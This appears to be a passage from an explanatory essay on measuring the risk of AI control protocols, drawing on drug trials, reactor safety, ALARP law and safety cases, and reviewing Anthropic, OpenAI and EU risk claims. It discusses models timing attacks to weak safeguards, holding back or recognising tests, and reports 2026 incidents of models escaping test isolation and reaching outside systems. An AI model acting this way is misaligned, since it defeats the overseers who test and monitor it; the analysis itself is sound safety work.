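Tests without any protocol are worth including even when the protocols' scores differ. The FDA accepts that a new drug works if it beats an established one, provided that the established one isn't harmful. If protocol P fails on 3% of attempts and protocol Q on 6%, P is better. But if the failure rate without a protocol is also 3%, P does nothing and Q makes matters worse, perhaps by giving the model an extra tool to misuse.

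A run without safeguards shows only that a test can detect a large effect. A test that can distinguish a 60% failure rate from 3% may not be able to distinguish 3% from 4%. Drug researchers check whether a trial can detect smaller differences by giving several doses. An evaluator could similarly have a monitor review all of a model's actions in one set of runs, half in another and none in a third. If the failure rate barely changes across the three sets, the test is probably not measuring what the monitor contributes.

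The guideline also warns against unfair comparisons, such as a trial that favours the new drug because many of its patients have already failed to respond to the old one. A blue team would make the same mistake if it compared a new protocol with an old one on tasks chosen because the old one had failed on them.

Even with these precautions, what the FDA calls absolute efficacy is the effect compared with a placebo under trial conditions. Comparing a protocol with unprotected runs likewise shows only how much the protocol achieves in the test.

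### Reactors and diseases do not plan

Several of the methods above assume that failures are not deliberately timed or targeted. That holds for pump failures and heart attacks, but a hostile model might wait to attack until a backup safeguard is out of service and choose the cases where protection is weakest.

The event tree is the method most weakened when a model can choose how to attack. Suppose a model has three ways to cause harm, which succeed 10%, 8% and 1% of the time, and a new safeguard blocks the first completely. If the model picks its method at random, the failure rate falls by more than half, from 6.3% to 3%. If it always picks the best method available, the rate falls only from 10% to 8%. The subtraction in RG 1.174 fails for the same reason. Changing a pump doesn't affect how often fires occur, but a safeguard on coding can lead the model to attack during database work instead,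 so the risks from the unchanged parts of the protocol no longer cancel. Multiplying separate failure rates may also give the wrong answer, because an attacker who can disable two safeguards at once is a shared cause of failure.

Medicine has a partly similar problem when bacteria become resistant to an antibiotic and earlier measurements of the drug's effect go out of date. But resistance spreads by selection over many infections, and hospitals can track it. An AI model could change its method from one attempt to the next in response to what it has learned about the protocol.

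A protocol's relative effect is therefore less likely to stay constant than a drug's. If the red team has found the best attack on the reference protocol but missed the best one on the new protocol, the ratio of their measured risks will be wrong. Multiplying that ratio by a local baseline will carry the error into the company's estimate, even if the baseline was measured carefully.

Assay sensitivity, a trial's ability to distinguish an effective treatment from an ineffective one, also matters when the opponent can plan. Whether failures come from chance or from a plan, equal scores for two protocols are ambiguous without an unprotected comparison, because both protocols may work or neither may. With a planning opponent, the scores may also be equal because the model held back.

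## Which decisions can rest on a ranking, and which need an absolute estimate?

A company that deploys an AI model under a control protocol makes several decisions, and some require much more information about risk than others.

| Decision | What the company needs to know |
|---|---|
| Which of two equally costly, equally useful protocols to use | Which one fails less often |
| Which weakness researchers should work on first | Roughly which repair would prevent the most harm for the effort |
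| Whether to pay more for a safer protocol | How many successful attacks the safer one would prevent |
| Whether to use the model at all | How likely a disaster is, and what likelihood is too high |

Choosing between two protocols of equal cost and usefulness requires only a ranking, because the one that fails less often is better whether the failure rates are 1% and 2% or 10% and 20%. Setting research priorities requires little more than a ranking, because a wrong choice usually wastes some effort and later results can correct it.

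To decide whether a safety measure is worth its price, a company needs to estimate how many percentage points it takes off the share of attacks that succeed. Suppose extra human review costs $600,000 a year and cuts that share from 4% to 1%, and each successful attack does $10 million of damage. The review saves $300,000 per attempted attack on average, so it pays for itself if the model makes at least two attempts a year. If it cut the share from 0.04% to 0.01%, also a fourfold improvement, it would pay for itself only at 200 attempts a year. The company may have little idea how many attempts to expect, but it only has to judge whether the number will reach the break-even point.

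Deciding whether to deploy a model takes more than a ranking of protocols, because the best protocol tested may still be too dangerous. Ranking deployment against leaving the model unused doesn't help either, because leaving it unused is always at least as safe. The company has to know how much risk deployment adds, which equals the total risk with the model deployed if the risk without it is zero.

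Developers sometimes argue that the risk without their model isn't zero, because a rival will release something just as dangerous. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the company may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but that it would first confirm that the risks had really changed. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that several developers measure risk relative to competitors, and warns that this could weaken standards across the industry. Suppose five companies each have an independent 1% chance of causing a disaster in a given year. The chance of at least one disaster is 4.9%. If all five let their risk rise to 2%, that chance rises to 9.6%, but a comparison between the companies would still show no difference.

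### What Anthropic claims

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives verbal ratings of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model acting on aims its developers did not intend). In a report on Claude Opus 4.6, it rated the risk "very low but not negligible". The later ratings below come from system cards, the safety documents that accompany new models: Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 and those for Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, and Claude Opus 5.5.

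| Model | Date in 2026 | Rating | Comparison or reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 30 June | Very low | Higher than for earlier Sonnet models |
| Opus 5 | 24 July | Very low | No more capable overall than Fable 5, which had the same rating |
| Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | Low | More uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests |
| Opus 5.5 | 22 September | Low | Unchanged from the August *Risk Report* |

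These are absolute claims, since "low" describes a size, not a rank. Some of the reasoning is relative, though. Anthropic found Opus 5 no more capable than Fable 5 and saw no new worrying tendencies, so it could use Fable 5's rating for both. This works if the comparison covers everything that matters and Fable 5's rating is right. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects to an earlier case in which Anthropic applied Claude Mythos Preview's risk profile to Opus 4.8. It argues that the reassurance goes further than the evidence, which includes behavioural tests of doubtful validity that the model might recognise as tests, but it does not claim that Opus 4.8 is unsafe.

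Anthropic attributed the change from "very low" to "low" to greater uncertainty, which can justify a higher risk rating even if the best estimate stays the same. Suppose the best estimate is 1 in 100,000, and the typical error grows from a factor of 3 to a factor of 10. The average over all possible values then rises from about 1.8 to about 14 in 100,000. The order of the models need not change. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the model as much less likely than recent ones to take actions that are hard to reverse, but its risk rating stayed at "low".

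Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) sets out the argument behind the rating as eight claims. One is that a model is very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. Another is that if such misalignment exists, safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe. These claims resemble the factors in the probability of catastrophe, with words in place of numbers. If "very unlikely" meant 2% and "somewhat likely" meant 60%, the chance of hidden misalignment that the safeguards would not contain would be 0.8%. If "very unlikely" meant 0.1% instead, it would be 0.04%. Readers can't compare the result with a limit unless they know what range of numbers each phrase covers.

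Four lines of evidence support the claim that hidden misalignment is very unlikely: experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, a review of how Anthropic trained the current models, and tests of their alignment. Each alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Four independent findings that each cut the odds by a factor of three would turn even odds into 1 to 81. But if the models recognised the tests, several of these findings could be wrong for the same reason. Anthropic lists the possibility that it underestimated evaluation awareness among the argument's limitations.

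METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reviewed this part of the report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes the review as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the document. Anthropic had the right to veto publication, though it redacted nothing and METR kept its conclusions. A review of this kind can find gaps in an argument but can't check the underlying data.

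### What OpenAI and the EU require

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* also states an absolute requirement in words. Under it, the company does not deploy a model with a High level of dangerous capability until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. In August 2026 OpenAI put its largest planned training run on hold. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) quotes the company as saying it wanted more evidence of alignment before proceeding. Knowing which of two protocols was better would not have shown whether OpenAI had enough evidence to proceed.

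In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should need structured safety documentation, ideally a full safety case, before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. A safety case argues that a system is safe enough, which *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) equates with not posing unacceptable risk, so its conclusion is a claim about absolute risk. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration and doubts they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new capabilities bring new and complex behaviour.

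The guidelines ask developers to gather evidence by checking their training data, repeatedly testing the isolation of training systems, monitoring models as they train, and tracking whether models recognise tests, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that several senior managers would review the safety case and that each could veto the run. The guidelines do not cover deployment, but OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, that it has introduced safety cases and also requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before it is released to the public.

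Describing risk as "low" or "sufficiently minimized" can support a decision only if the company has said how much risk it will accept. Stelling and colleagues scored 12 developers' safety frameworks against practice in other high-risk industries. All 12 scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance, often because their thresholds used terms such as "severe" without measurable conditions. A company without a stated tolerance still accepts some level of risk through the safeguards it chooses, but outsiders can't tell what that level is or notice when it rises.

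The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, requires an absolute judgement of risk. Companies that sign it must set criteria for accepting systemic risk, meaning large-scale risk from the most capable models. They may proceed with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable after allowing a safety margin. Signing is one way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act, and Stelling and colleagues note that signatories must give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office. But each company writes its own criteria, so two companies could reach opposite conclusions about the same risk. The code also allows a relative judgement when a company decides how much outside testing to do. The company may skip some of that testing if its model is similar to, or safer than, one whose risks it has already assessed in full and found acceptable.

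Which models a framework covers also matters. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company meets the AI Act and a California law, applies to models the company has released. It covers models used internally only in some cases, for risks from getting around oversight.

### As low as reasonably practicable

British safety law has a way to judge precautions without estimating every risk precisely. Employers must reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable. In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a miner killed when an unsupported roadway collapsed, the Court of Appeal held that employers need not take every physically possible precaution, but may refuse one only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove.

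For a protocol, the rule might work as follows:

largest cost the company must bear = disproportion factor × reduction in expected harm

Suppose a safeguard cuts the yearly chance of a $1 billion accident from 0.5% to 0.3%, which prevents $2 million of expected harm a year. If the disproportion factor is three, the company has to adopt the safeguard at any cost up to $6 million a year. If the safeguard costs $1 million a year, the company could have overestimated the benefit by a factor of nearly six and still reach the right decision.

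An employer's comparison of cost with risk reduction applies only when the risk falls between two limits. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), Britain's Health and Safety Executive suggested that a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public, is normally intolerable however expensive it would be to reduce. It regards a risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable.

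The upper limit on risk still requires an absolute estimate, which is hard to make for a capable AI model. A company might be able to show that each added safeguard is worth its cost, but not that the remaining risk is tolerable.

These limits are also hard to apply to a global disaster. A 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of killing everyone would keep each person's risk at the limit for the public, but it would mean about 800,000 expected deaths a year. The Health and Safety Executive judges accidents that kill many people at once more strictly. It suggested treating an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its chance is more than 1 in 5,000 a year, but there is no agreed way to extend that figure to billions of deaths. Weighing costs is also difficult at this scale, because the expected harm of even a very unlikely global disaster is so large that almost no safeguard would be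 grossly disproportionate.

Employers can usually show that they have done enough about familiar hazards by following established good practice, but frontier AI has little of it. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) point out in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* that engineering standards for cars and aircraft define how much assurance work a given level of risk requires, but that no such standard exists for frontier AI. Companies therefore have to decide for themselves when they have done enough, which lets them overstate the cost of safeguards they would rather avoid.

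### Confidence in the argument

British companies often use a safety case to argue that a system is safe. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal practice to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. The conclusion that a system is acceptably safe doesn't establish how confident anyone should be that the argument for it is right.

Assurance 2.0, a method by the safety researchers Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, deals with that question. Its users check that the argument is logically sound, weigh the evidence for each part, and search for defeaters, which are specific reasons a claim might be false. They then refute each defeater, change the system or the argument to deal with it, or record it as a remaining doubt. They can also express their overall confidence as a probability.

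This probability is separate from any probability in the claim itself. Barrett and colleagues compare it to a forecaster who predicts sunshine and whose forecasts are right 95% of the time. Suppose a safety case concludes that the chance of catastrophe is at most 1 in 10,000, and its reviewers are 95% confident in the argument. If the chance would be 1% in the cases where the argument is wrong, the overall chance could be

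0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0006

or 6 in 10,000. Most of that comes from the 5% of doubt, so making the claimed limit even stricter would hardly help.

Barrett and colleagues applied the method to a small part of a safety case about cyberattacks, with seven components that all had to hold. To reach 95% confidence overall, they needed 99.3% confidence in each. They calculated this in two ways:

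- Product: 0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95
- Sum of doubts: 1 − 7 × 0.007 ≈ 0.95

Multiplying the confidence in each component gives the overall confidence if the components are independent. Subtracting the sum of the doubts from 100% gives a lower limit even if they aren't. With 90% confidence in each of seven components, the first method gives 48% and the second gives 30%. A complete safety case has many more components, and Barrett and colleagues doubt that developers can reach such high confidence in judgements about the future. They add that the required confidence might be lower if several different arguments supported the same claim, since the conclusion could still hold if one of them failed.

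Another weakness is the source of the individual probabilities. To make them more reproducible, Barrett and colleagues propose having several language models act as a panel of experts and revise their estimates in rounds. That could help reviewers repeat the procedure, but similar models may make the same mistakes. The list of defeaters also depends on what people think to ask, so Barrett and colleagues want outside challengers whose task is to find flaws.

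The list of doubts may be more useful than the final percentage. A company can rank doubts by how much they affect the conclusion, how likely they are to be justified and how much work it would take to resolve them. This ranking requires only rough comparisons, and the company can use it to improve a system even when nobody can estimate the total risk well.

More broadly, Feakins and colleagues argue that AI researchers too often use safety cases to claim that a finished system is safe because tests found nothing wrong. Aircraft are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout their design and development, and testing is only one part of the argument. Feakins and colleagues also object to splitting the case by stage of development, since decisions at one stage affect risks at another. That objection also applies to OpenAI's September guidelines if companies use them without a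 matching case for deployment. Another danger is "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms a decision already made. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research has criticised AI safety cases for their effect on people's thinking and would rather have developers concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that making a safety case properly involves collecting evidence about risk from the start.

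### When the test is not isolated

Every absolute claim depends on assumptions. Tests of dangerous abilities assume that the model cannot affect anything outside the test, and in 2026 that assumption failed several times. In July, OpenAI's models got past internet restrictions during internal cybersecurity tests and compromised systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Hürriyet Daily News, *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*). Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that models had reached real organisations during evaluations (eWeek, *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*). In September another OpenAI model gained limited internet access, and the company halted training of its most capable models until 1 October (Reuters, in The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security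 overhaul*, 2026).

The effect on an estimate can be large even if the assumption rarely fails:

risk of a test = P(isolation holds) × risk if it holds + P(isolation fails) × risk if it fails

Suppose a test has a one in a million chance of causing serious harm if isolation holds and a 1 in 100 chance if it fails. If isolation fails once in 1,000 tests, the overall risk is about 11 in a million, or 11 times the risk when isolation holds. The idea that running a model without safeguards for comparison has no downside except the computing time it uses also assumes that isolation holds.

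### What monitoring can correct

Once a model is in use, a company can compare its estimates with what happens. One way is to treat the original estimate as if it came from a certain number of earlier observations, then add the new ones:

new estimate = (assumed incidents + observed incidents) / (assumed tasks + observed tasks)

Suppose a company expects one unauthorised action per 100,000 tasks and gives this estimate the weight of 100,000 observed tasks. If it then sees nine incidents in 400,000 tasks, the new estimate is 10 in 500,000, twice the original. If monitoring catches only half the incidents, the true count is probably about 18, and the new estimate should be nearly four times the original.

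Real use can also reveal kinds of failure that no test included. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model built for long tasks. Staff saw failures that pre-deployment tests had missed and paused access to the model. They used the failures to build new tests and extend monitoring, then restored limited access.

Such corrections depend on somebody noticing the incidents and reporting them. OpenAI published six reports of unexpected behaviour in September but said that they do not show how often it occurs. The company acknowledged some other incidents only after outsiders reported them, according to The Standard's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* (2026). Monitoring can also be faulty. METR and Redwood Research found weaknesses that could have left hundreds of an agent's actions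 unmonitored. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its production safeguards, though the reviewers had not verified this when The Straits Times reported it.

Response time is another limit. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of discovering a concern, and that staff should pause the activity if they cannot rule out a real problem within 30 minutes. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. These times may be fast enough for a slow series of intrusions, but an action that does its damage in five minutes would be over before anyone ordered a stop.

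If the damage is permanent, a better estimate afterwards is of little use. Stelling and colleagues note that other industries improved safety gradually by learning from accidents, and that irreversible or global harm would remove this opportunity. A clean record is also weak evidence about the size of the risk. Suppose the yearly chance of catastrophe is either 1% or 0.01%, and both seem equally likely. One year without a catastrophe lowers the probability that the chance is 1% only from 50% to 49.8%, and ten such years lower it to about 47.5%.

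Policymakers face a similar difficulty, which the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the evidence dilemma. Acting early may entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed to serious harm.
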